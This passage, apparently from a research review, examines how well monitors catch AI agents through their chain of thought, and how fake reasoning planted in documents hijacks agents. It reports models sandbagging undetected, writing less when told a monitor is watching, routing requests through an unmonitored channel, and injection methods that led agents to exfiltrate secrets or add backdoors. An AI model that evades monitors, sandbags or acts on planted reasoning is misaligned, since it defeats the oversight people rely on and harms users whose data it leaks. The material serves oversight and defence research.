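With access to reasoning, monitors caught GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, in an average of 80% of the runs in which it completed the side task, compared with 52% without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average across monitors rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had GPT-5's original reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain the smaller gain. Monitors also caught Claude more often without reasoning, which left less room for improvement. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the two agents' figures come from different mixes of runs.

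METR has corrected the GPT-5 result twice. It first reported 39% without reasoning and 92% with it, then changed these figures to 30% and 88%, and in July 2026 changed them to the current 52% and 80%. The corrected gain is 28 percentage points, but the introduction to METR's report still gives a gain of more than 50, which fits only the old figures.

The transcripts suggest that reading the reasoning helped monitors because, in some side tasks, the agent could work out the answer in its chain of thought and then write a single number in a notes file. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions would see just an ordinary note.

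In other runs, the actions contained enough evidence, but the monitor dismissed it. One agent wrote the secret phrase in its notes as if it were guessing a password, searched the file to check that the phrase was there, and then added it again. A GPT-5 monitor without access to the reasoning rated this run at 0.03, below its threshold of 0.12. In another case, GPT-4o noted that an agent was running a program that searches for security holes but concluded that this could be part of the main task. More text will not necessarily help a monitor that explains away suspicious actions, and an agent's bad arguments can lead the monitor to explain away more of them.

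METR did not train the agents to do two tasks at once or push them to conceal their reasoning, so the 80% rate applies to an agent that takes little care over what it writes in its reasoning. METR used few tasks, and it had fewer runs with visible reasoning because it could use only main tasks that were already public for them. The alarm thresholds were also imprecise. Even with 120 innocent runs, about six determine where a 5% threshold falls, and the widest confidence intervals for individual pairs of agent and monitor spanned about 50 percentage points. The improvement for GPT-5 is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

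### Problems with the scores

OpenAI found a fault in its intervention tests after publishing them. The original method kept every question on which the change appeared to make the behaviour more common. It compared only 30 runs with the change to 30 without, and in samples that small an apparent increase often happens by chance. In a simulation where the change had no effect, the method still kept about half the questions.

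This produced a misleading result in a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). Monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run, as if the model had learned to hide its intentions. Guan and colleagues inspected the runs and found that many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so the monitor was losing points for not detecting sandbagging where there was none.

The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the change has a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score, so a lucky result that qualifies a question for the test cannot also inflate its score. If fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, OpenAI does not report a score. The later part of the sandbagging run fell below that limit, so the apparent decline disappeared from the results. OpenAI also used the new method for the scores it added to the published safety reports of o3 and three GPT-5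 models.

Even with better filtering, models are still hard to compare, because a hint that sways one model may have no effect on another. The two models can then be scored on different questions, and part of any difference between their scores may come from that selection.

Fu and colleagues identified a more basic problem with the intervention score. They wanted to know how many of the outcomes that the change really caused were flagged by the monitor, which they call *causal recall*. They proved that the adjusted true positive rate in g-mean² is only an upper limit on this number, and they derived a lower limit:

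(flag rate + R − 1) ÷ R, or zero if that is negative

In the invented example, this is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47. The monitor flagged 48 deletions, but 20 of those could have happened anyway, so it may have caught only 28 of the 60 deletions that the sentence caused. Using the lower limit instead of the upper one reduces the score from 0.72 to 0.42. More runs would not close this gap, because we would still not know what the agent would have done in each run without the sentence. The gap disappears only if the agent never deletes the file without the sentence.

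The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. After Fu and colleagues trained one small model to be easier to monitor, its score on a set of logic questions rose by 12.45 points out of 100 with the upper limit and fell by 6.22 with the lower. OpenAI appears to accept the point. Fu and colleagues report that a research note by Guan and others, released on 20 October 2026, derives equivalent limits.

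They trained models to describe how a change in the input had affected them, which is the opposite approach to penalising "bad thoughts". They tried three training methods on three models with three monitors. With the upper limit, the average score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and with the lower limit it rose in 26. A Mistral model gained the most, going from about 46 to 76 points with the upper limit. They did not test whether the improvement holds when a model tries to evade its monitor.

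The other two kinds of test depend on the researchers' answer key. In a process test, a model may find a valid solution that the experts did not list, and a monitor that describes it accurately will lose points. In an outcome-property test, a coding task that the researchers thought impossible may have an honest solution, and a monitor that correctly reports no cheating would then be marked wrong. Outsiders can check only part of the suite for such errors, because OpenAI did not release evaluations that rely on private or restricted data.

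Intervention and process tests mostly measure whether a model writes down what influenced it or how it solved a problem. A model that does this reliably on a maths question might still leave out its reasons for deleting a log.

### From staged tests to real use

These experiments are good evidence that reading an agent's reasoning helps monitors, on average, detect misbehaviour that researchers defined in advance and, in most cases, provoked. They do not measure how often monitors would detect rare behaviour that nobody anticipated. Researchers could not label such behaviour in advance, and a monitor's instructions might not mention it.

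Even for known misbehaviour, a monitor that scores well in tests can raise mostly false alarms if the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves sabotage, and a monitor catches 80% of sabotage while flagging 5% of innocent runs. Out of a million runs, it would catch 80 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 50,000 innocent ones, so about one alarm in 626 would be real. Neither g-mean² nor METR's catch rate reflects how rare the behaviour is.

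Agents may also behave differently in tests. OpenAI warns that its evaluations may be unrealistic and that models may increasingly recognise them as tests. As models become better behaved, there may be too few examples of misbehaviour to measure. Tests on ordinary tasks would still work, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well they predict real failures.

Collecting unprompted misbehaviour is one way to make the evidence more realistic. METR (2025) built a dataset of such examples, called MALT, because it was already using monitors to check its evaluations and had no reliable way to check the monitors. People reviewed the transcripts, which also include prompted examples. The unprompted ones still come from METR's own test tasks, and the labels concentrate on reward hacking and sandbagging, which METR already knew to look for.

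An operator would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged runs to learn what its monitor misses in real use. In the sabotage example, the monitor misses 20 bad runs in a million, so investigators would need to examine about 47,500 unflagged runs, on average, to find one.

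## When a complete reasoning trace still misleads the monitor

A monitor can read everything an agent wrote and still reach the wrong verdict. The agent may have done the important part of its reasoning without writing it down, or written it in language that people struggle to follow. The text may not match the computation behind the agent's action. Even a readable and accurate account can persuade the monitor that a harmful action was acceptable.

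Better logging fixes none of these problems. In the payments example, even a complete log shows only that the agent cited a line from the compaction summary before it deleted the file, not whether it would have kept the file without that line.

### Five conditions, and what developers report about them

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) argue that reading a model's reasoning works as a safeguard only if five conditions hold. For each condition, they propose something developers should publish. They then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and gave all three the same marks.

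| Condition | How it can fail | What developers should publish | Mark for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | It reasons internally, without text | Raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the reasoning | It drifts into compressed or unusual language | A readability score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
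| The reasoning reflects the computation | It is a justification added afterwards, or hides its real content | Results from several faithfulness tests | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, colludes with the model or is too easily persuaded | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it | Partial |
| The reasoning tells the monitor more than actions alone | The reasoning is too poor to help, or action-only monitors catch up | Detection rates with and without the reasoning | Full |

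A partial mark usually means the company covered only one method or type of task, published the result in a research paper instead of the model's safety report, or gave summaries in place of raw data. The marks show how much a company publishes, not how easy its models are to monitor. The companies also define and test properties such as readability differently, so nobody can rank their models from the published figures.

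OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, and that Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class.

### Reasoning without text

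In one generation, OpenAI's models appear to have become able to do much more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra solved competition maths problems with no written reasoning, and OpenAI published the results. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems with a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes, a measure of difficulty based on how long people need, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

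OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, but Astra often writes very little even with reasoning on. At medium reasoning effort, it produced short or empty chains of thought noticeably more often than Sol did. If an agent can do a task without writing out its reasoning, its monitor can check only its actions.

Schulz (2025) proposes that a developer argue a model is safe by showing first that it lacks dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous ability the chain of thought gives it. This argument weakens as models do more without writing out their reasoning, because the first part becomes harder to show.

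Press reports in September 2026 said that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more reasoning between written words. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. They want outside evaluators to receive details of a model's architecture because a chain of thought can look normal while the model does much of its reasoning elsewhere. They also cite a proposal by researchers at Redwood Research for developers to report *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

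### Reasoning that is hard to read

AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol. People could generally follow it, but it contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear, some of which would probably make sense with the right context. AISI tested only single exchanges, while agents mostly do longer tasks. It has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning gets harder to read in the later steps of those tasks.

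Compressed language is the easiest of these failures to notice, because anyone who opens the log can see it. In an October 2026 report on a misbehaving agent, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its subagents' original reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that OpenAI did this because readers would have struggled to follow the original. An investigator who relies on such a translation must trust whoever wrote it.

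Readable reasoning can still be hard to monitor. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation" but said in the same safety report that the model was harder to monitor.

### Reasoning that does not reflect the computation

Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a readable chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test detects them all:

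- **Justification after the fact.** The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Intervention tests can reveal this.
- **Text as scaffolding.** The model needs the extra computation that it gets by writing more words, but the words do not describe that computation. Testers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and check whether the model's performance falls as expected.
- **Steganography.** The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Testers reword the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

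In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change. This looks like justification after the fact. Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol on this test even when both models reasoned at length.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can use steganography. It gave the model programming tasks and secretly added maths problems that normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra had to hide each numerical answer in its code. It solved the problems, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected the maths. The monitor had an advantage because its instructions were to look for irrelevant maths.

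A model that can leave revealing thoughts out of its text does not need a hidden code to mislead a monitor. Researchers call this ability *controllability* and measure it by telling the model how to write its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase. In one example, OpenAI asked a model, Astra, which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. In its chain of thought, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, but it still answered correctly.

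Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on Astra's chains of thought, and quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the difference. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Controllability had not risen this way in earlier models.

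The other two developers reported much smaller changes, according to Davies and Bearman. With the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 showed "slightly increased" controllability over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, as two configurations of one model. Google DeepMind found that, after accounting for length, Gemini 4 Argon was no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

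Davies and Bearman treat a model's ability to control its reasoning as a likely prerequisite for deliberate concealment, which makes that ability an early warning. A model that has it may never use it to deceive anyone.

### Checking the text against activations

Researchers with access to a model can compare its written reasoning with its internal activations. Li and colleagues did this to test whether evidence that reasoning is faithful also shows that a monitor can use that reasoning. They count a reasoning step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output.

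The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, 200 tasks that involved looking for security holes in code. They fed each analysis back into the model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's activations whether the text contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

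These scores are weak evidence about faithfulness. Classifiers given only the text did about as well, and a model's activations will reflect text it has just processed. In 170 of the 200 cases, the researchers' processing had also removed the reasoning and kept only the explanation that followed it.

Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering the activations. They neutralised the pattern that their probe associated with identifying a vulnerability and reran the model on 59 tasks. The model's verdict changed in 15 of them, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random patterns. The pattern therefore seems to influence the answer, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs of outputs.

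In a second study, Li and colleagues told a model that a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong answer, and on 48 questions it switched from the right answer to the professor's. To try to locate the cause inside the model, they copied activations from runs without the endorsement into runs with it, using seven procedures. None established a location where copying restored the right answer more in the affected cases than in the unaffected ones. In a selected set of cases, 73% of the written traces mentioned the professor, but they could not establish that the professor had influenced the model in the way the traces described.

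Activations exist even when the model writes nothing, so they might reveal reasoning that never reaches the log. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations instead of written reasoning. Someone still has to decide what such a monitor should look for and collect examples of it. Li and colleagues' activation probes did no better than reading the text, so their study does not show that activations would improve a monitor today.

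### Monitors that accept a bad argument

Even a faithful trace can mislead a monitor. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to behave in ways that its later instructions forbade. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, then gave it a written constitution that told it to avoid harm. As training went on, the model broke the constitution more often and produced more *motivated reasoning*, arguing for a conclusion it already favoured. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to change.

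The monitor was a copy of Llama 3 8B without the extra training. It judged each response twice, once from the final answer alone and once with the reasoning included. Howe and Carroll counted the violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but judged acceptable when it also had the reasoning. The count rose during training in all five of their settings. With a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the count was only 0 to 2 out of 60 responses.

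The count leaves out any cases in which the reasoning helped, so it does not show that the small monitor would have done better overall without it. But it does show a risk in using small monitors to save money, as developers often do because they have so much text to check. The small monitors were the ones the arguments fooled.

### Monitors that check the answer instead of the argument

A monitor may also look thorough when it has mainly compared the conclusion with a trusted answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, all written by three leading models and with no planted errors. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Those 24 resemble a cheating agent's work because the result looks fine but the method is not.

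Eight monitors looked for errors in the reasoning, with and without the correct answer. Their average accuracy, with sound and faulty solutions weighted equally, was 64% without the answer and 80% with it. To find out why, Yeadon and colleagues examined each type of solution separately, then gave seven of the monitors false answers labelled as correct.

| Type of solution | Answer given to the monitor | Change in how often monitors reported an error |
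|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The true answer, compared with none | Up 30 percentage points |
| Right answer, faulty reasoning | The true answer, compared with none | Down 8 points, which may be chance |
| Wrong answer | The solution's own wrong answer, compared with the true one | Down 66 points |
| Right answer, sound reasoning | A wrong answer, compared with the true one | Up 58 points |

Seeing the correct answer helped monitors notice wrong conclusions, but there was no evidence that it helped them find faulty reasoning behind right ones. When a false answer made monitors reject a sound solution, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning 83% of the time. Anyone reading those verdicts would think the monitor had found a flaw in the argument.

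The result for right answers with faulty reasoning comes from only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to decide the labels for 16 of them. The solutions also contained physics errors, not sabotage. But a monitor could make the same mistake in the payments example, where the agent's new total matches the bank's figure. A monitor that treats this match as proof of good work would miss the deleted approvals.

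Li and colleagues found that monitors can misjudge reasoning even when given every relevant document. For each security task, they gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and asked it to label the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across analyses from three models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect and most of the others as partially correct.

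In one case, the jury accepted a claim that a program would write past the end of its memory, although the functions all stop at the same point and the memory was large enough. A human expert given the same material rejected the claim. The researchers deliberately included many cases that monitors get wrong, so the jury would probably do better on an ordinary sample. Its failures still show that a monitor's mistake is not evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

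### What monitors could and could not catch in Astra

OpenAI ran its standard monitoring tests on Astra and Sol, using Sol as the monitor for both. At most lengths, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, both from its reasoning alone and from its reasoning and actions together. Most of the gap in reasoning-only monitoring came from shorter chains of thought that left out or softened the evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

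Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from its actions alone, but part of that improvement is not reassuring, because it came from Astra being worse at hiding a leak. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in places such as acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

OpenAI also tested what happens when Astra has a reason to avoid detection. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy storage system, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that a monitor was reading the reasoning but could not see actions. Astra wrote much less, although nobody had told it to hide, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also read the actions caught every one.

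Monitoring actions gave similar protection in a test of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems. Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that saw everything. In one exception, Astra sent a model's requests through an unmonitored route and described this as a permitted test, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

Seeing a model's actions helps a monitor much less with sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, the same monitor caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, which is given both reasoning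 and actions, caught 2.1% on the programming tasks and almost none on the questions.

### How much confidence should remain

These results have divided people who used to agree. TNW (2026) reported a dispute over Astra between Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper asked developers to publish monitorability results and weigh them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI published the results and released Astra.

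OpenAI argues that written reasoning remains useful evidence. Most of the evasion occurred when testers asked for it, and Astra could not hide reasoning that a task required, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do with little written reasoning. OpenAI went ahead mainly because its tests also found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. If later models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects that it would "soon have significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

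Critics of the release say that confidence should already have fallen. The sandbagging results support them, since OpenAI itself concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The claim that the risk is limited is also weaker than it sounds, because reasoning can serve a harmful purpose without looking suspicious. In the maths test, the reasoning that Astra needed also revealed what it was doing. But the agent in the payments example could work out in full which files overlap and which script reads them without ever writing down why it wanted one of them removed.

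The evidence that Astra behaves better is also limited. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra. But in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this, and because it had three days for testing, Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

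The critics have the better case about traces that contain nothing suspicious. Such traces are weaker evidence of innocence than they were a model generation ago, and they are weakest on short tasks that the model could have done without writing out its reasoning. A monitor still has good reason to investigate when an agent writes "Let's hack."

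## How text posing as an agent's own reasoning takes effect

An outsider can write text that a model mistakes for its own earlier reasoning. Researchers call this *reasoning-trace injection* or *thought injection*. It creates a new problem for monitors, because an agent's later reasoning can be readable and faithful but still be based on a decision the agent never made.

### One sequence of text

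The harness gives the model its input as one long sequence of text, which often includes the model's earlier reasoning. That reasoning has no separate channel. Software puts *role tags* around each part of the text to identify it as system instructions, a user's message, reasoning, a reply or a tool result.

The tags also indicate how the model should treat the text. It should follow a user's message and use a tool result as information without obeying it. It should trust its own reasoning and act on the conclusions, since reasoning would be useless if the model had to redo it every time. Outsiders usually can't insert a real tag, because providers break up any typed imitation.

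In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in a web page or document and hopes the model will treat it as the user's. The supplier's document in the payments example contained a similar request, though perhaps an innocent one, and the agent noted that it had not come from the user. A reasoning-trace injection in the same document would look like the agent's own notes, saying that the agent had already considered the deletion and decided it was allowed. The agent would then see the deletion as a question it had already settled, rather than as a request from someone else.

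Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, measured how strongly models follow text that is actually inside their reasoning. They asked three open-weight models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the models' reasoning a decision to leave out an obvious choice. The models normally included that choice more than 99% of the time. With the inserted text, they included it 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason given.

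The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the three models admitted it in 1%, 5% and 18% of cases, and otherwise gave unrelated explanations. They admitted milder reasons more often, in up to 71% of cases for one model. Questioning an agent afterwards is therefore an unreliable way to find planted reasoning.

Unlike the supplier, Hao and colleagues could edit the reasoning itself. In a small case study, they put the same text in the user's message instead, and the model attributed it to the user. An outsider who can write only in messages or documents therefore needs some other way to make the text pass as the model's own reasoning.

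### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that writing style alone can be enough for text to pass as a model's own reasoning. On their account, a model judges who wrote a passage partly by how it sounds, and often relies on the style when it conflicts with the role tag.

Their key experiment tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. For each request, another model wrote fake reasoning that imitated the tested model's style and concluded that the request was allowed. The researchers added this reasoning to the user's message. Without it, the six models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests. With it, three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%.

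The researchers then had the fake reasoning rewritten in ordinary prose that made the same argument, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. A model assessing an outsider's argument should have rejected the absurd ones more often.

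Ye and colleagues also examined the models' activations. They took neutral text from the web, put identical passages inside different role tags, and trained probes to tell from the activations which tag surrounded each passage. Since the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran them on a conversation about gardening and measured how strongly the model's real reasoning registered as reasoning:

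| Tags on the conversation | Average probability the probe gave to "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as the user's message | 85% |

Removing or changing the tags made almost no difference, so the style of the text seems to affect the activations in the same way as a reasoning tag. This result comes from one conversation with one model, gpt-oss-20b. A larger test on four models had a similar result for text written by users. When that text was tagged as a tool result, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that it was a user's message.

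The attack also worked on agents. The researchers asked agents to summarise 100 web pages, each containing a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. With an ordinary injected command, agents tried to send the file in 0% to 2% of runs, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding fake reasoning to the same command raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

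Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe Claude models writing text that sounds like a user's command and later treating it as a real one. An agent that did this could act on an approval that no person gave.

The attack worked more often when the fake reasoning registered more strongly as reasoning on the probes, with success rising from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. This doesn't establish that role confusion was the cause, because the groups mixed the original fakes with the rewritten ones, and something else about the style could have raised both the score and the success rate.

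Mogford reproduced the main effects on gpt-oss-20b and tried to settle this by changing the activations while leaving the text unchanged. Shifting them along the probe's "reasoning" direction barely affected success. Shifting them along a direction chosen to change compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak. A stronger method, replacing the activations for the whole planted passage, cut success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of a similar size did the same. Mogford used only 16 requests and concluded that the cause was unresolved.

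In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that the rewriting experiment is hard to interpret because rewriting changes many things at once. The author considers the paper's test of ordinary prompt injection cleaner, because the command stayed the same and only the text introducing it varied, for example by claiming that it came from the user. The attack's success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as a user's message. There is therefore strong evidence that style matters, but the evidence that it works by changing how the model internally identifies the speaker is weaker for fake reasoning than for fake commands.

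### Short injections, with and without tags

Imitation tags can still help an attacker. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) found this in *ChatInject*, where they used the tags to disguise commands. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested tags and style on newer open-weight models in two studies.

The first study gave each model a fictional bank's records for 150 customers, with rules against revealing them. The researchers wrote 100 short injections. Some were claims that the model had already verified the user, some were imitations of the structure of its output, and others were invented notes from earlier in the session. The researchers put each injection in a user's message, followed by a request for customer data. They ran every injection ten times on three models, with and without thinking tags, for a total of 6,000 tests. They counted an attack as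 successful if the model wrote out any complete item from the records, in either its reasoning or its answer.

| Model | Success without thinking tags | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

Tags more than tripled the success rate of injections on GLM, raised it somewhat on the smaller Qwen model and made no clear difference on the larger one. Most of the increase on GLM came from injections that imitated the structure of a model's output, whose success rate rose from 1.2% to 17.5%. A result about tags on one model may therefore not hold for another.

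### Leaks that appear only in the reasoning

Of the 629 runs that leaked data, 67.7% did so only in the final answer, 11.4% in both the answer and the reasoning, and 20.8% only in the reasoning. A monitor that read only final answers would have missed about 131 leaks. In some of those runs, the final answer may have been a proper refusal, since models sometimes recognised an attack but still wrote out protected data while reasoning about it.

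The harm from such a leak depends on who can read the reasoning. If the provider hides it, the attacker may get nothing. If the application displays it or passes it to another program, the data has leaked. A log that stores the reasoning also contains the private records, which may be less protected there than in the original database. A filter for private data therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer. In this case the check would be simple, because the leaked items matched the database exactly.

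Illendula and colleagues say that the models refused every request in initial tests without injections, but they don't report whether the reasoning behind those refusals contained customer data. Some of the reasoning-only leaks in the one-fifth figure might therefore have happened without the injections.

They also warn that removing tags can move leaks into the reasoning, because on two models a larger share of leaks appeared only in the reasoning when there were no tags. Judging by their percentages, the number of these leaks rose from about 18 to 33 on the smaller Qwen model but fell from about 19 to 11 on GLM, which leaked much less overall without tags.

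### Injections written in an agent's own style

The second study tested whether planted reasoning could make an agent take harmful actions. The agents ran on two large models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, inside an isolated network. Each agent had to summarise a business document that contained the injection. One attack was designed to make the agent open a connection that gave an outside machine access to secret files. The other was designed to make it add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a code repository, which took several steps.

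To obtain realistic reasoning, the researchers openly asked each model to do the harmful task and copied its chain of thought. They then planted this text in documents for the same model and for the other one. A third version gave the task as ordinary instructions. The study covered two tasks, two agents and three kinds of text, each with and without tags. The researchers ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. They reviewed every transcript by hand and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole task.

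| Agent's model | Planted text | Remote access, tags | Remote access, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own reasoning | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM's reasoning | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Its own reasoning | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax's reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
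| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MiniMax was much more vulnerable than GLM, especially to its own reasoning inside thinking tags. GLM's own reasoning worked on GLM in at most 8 of 50 runs, and never for the backdoor. The zeros do not prove that either agent is safe, because an attack that works a few per cent of the time can easily fail 50 times in a row.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) suggests one possible reason for the advantage of a model's own text. Five models read their own answers and one another's, and each was most certain about the next word when reading its own. A model's own text therefore affects it differently, even when the text looks to a person much like another model's answer. The study measured certainty and did not test whether a model obeys what it reads.

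Illendula and colleagues also recorded how often the agent's final answer failed to mention the injection:

| Agent's model | Planted text | Remote access, tags | Remote access, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own reasoning | 71% | 65% | 68% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM's reasoning | 80% | 91% | 77% | 84% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Ordinary instructions | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
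| GLM-5.2 | Its own reasoning | 100% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax's reasoning | 92% | 22% | 86% | 42% |
| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary instructions | 18% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

These figures include failed attacks, so an agent whose answer doesn't mention the injection did not necessarily follow it. With GLM's own reasoning in tags, no answer in the remote-access test mentioned the injection, although only 16% of the attacks succeeded. A user who read only the summary could not have told the successful attacks from the failed ones. Some percentages, such as 71%, are impossible with exactly 50 runs, so the numbers of runs behind this table are uncertain.

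Illendula and colleagues conclude that tags make agents less likely to report an injection. That holds in five of the eight comparisons that used planted reasoning, but MiniMax, as the agent, mentioned GLM's reasoning less often when the tags were absent.

The harmful actions were much easier to see than the injection. Summarising a document does not normally require opening a network connection or changing a code repository, so a monitor that read the tool calls could flag either one. Such a monitor would have more trouble catching a planted decision that led to a more ordinary action, such as deleting a file in the payments example.

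### How far the results extend

The agent study does not isolate the effect of style. Reasoning copied from a model also contains that model's plan for the task, which may suit the model better than another model's plan. The ordinary instructions described the task as a security exercise, so they differed from the copied reasoning in content as well as voice. Illendula and colleagues say that future tests should vary style and plan separately. The rewriting experiment by Ye and colleagues is better evidence about style because they tried to keep the argument the same.

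Illendula and colleagues tested only open-weight models, with one data-leak task and two agent tasks. An attacker can run an open-weight model privately and copy its reasoning, which is harder with a closed model that returns only summaries. Still, Ye and colleagues got some closed models to include samples of their reasoning style in their answers, so hiding the reasoning does not fully protect a model.

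A model may be vulnerable even if it is large or resists other attacks. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models in the families it tested were worse than smaller ones at resisting harmful text planted in their reasoning, although they were better at resisting it in the user's message.

 

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models, when asked, could sometimes tell that someone had inserted or altered their earlier output. Style was a major cue. The models rarely mentioned the tampering unless asked, so an agent may treat planted text differently without showing this in its trace.

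Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that leading closed models could mostly resist their attack. The models seemed to do this by becoming suspicious of reasoning that didn't sound like their own, rather than by reliably identifying its source. Ye and colleagues consider this a safety problem in itself, because a model that learns to distrust reasoning may also stop acting on its real reasoning, so a monitor could no longer rely on that reasoning to explain what the agent does.

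## Tests of methods for detecting planted reasoning

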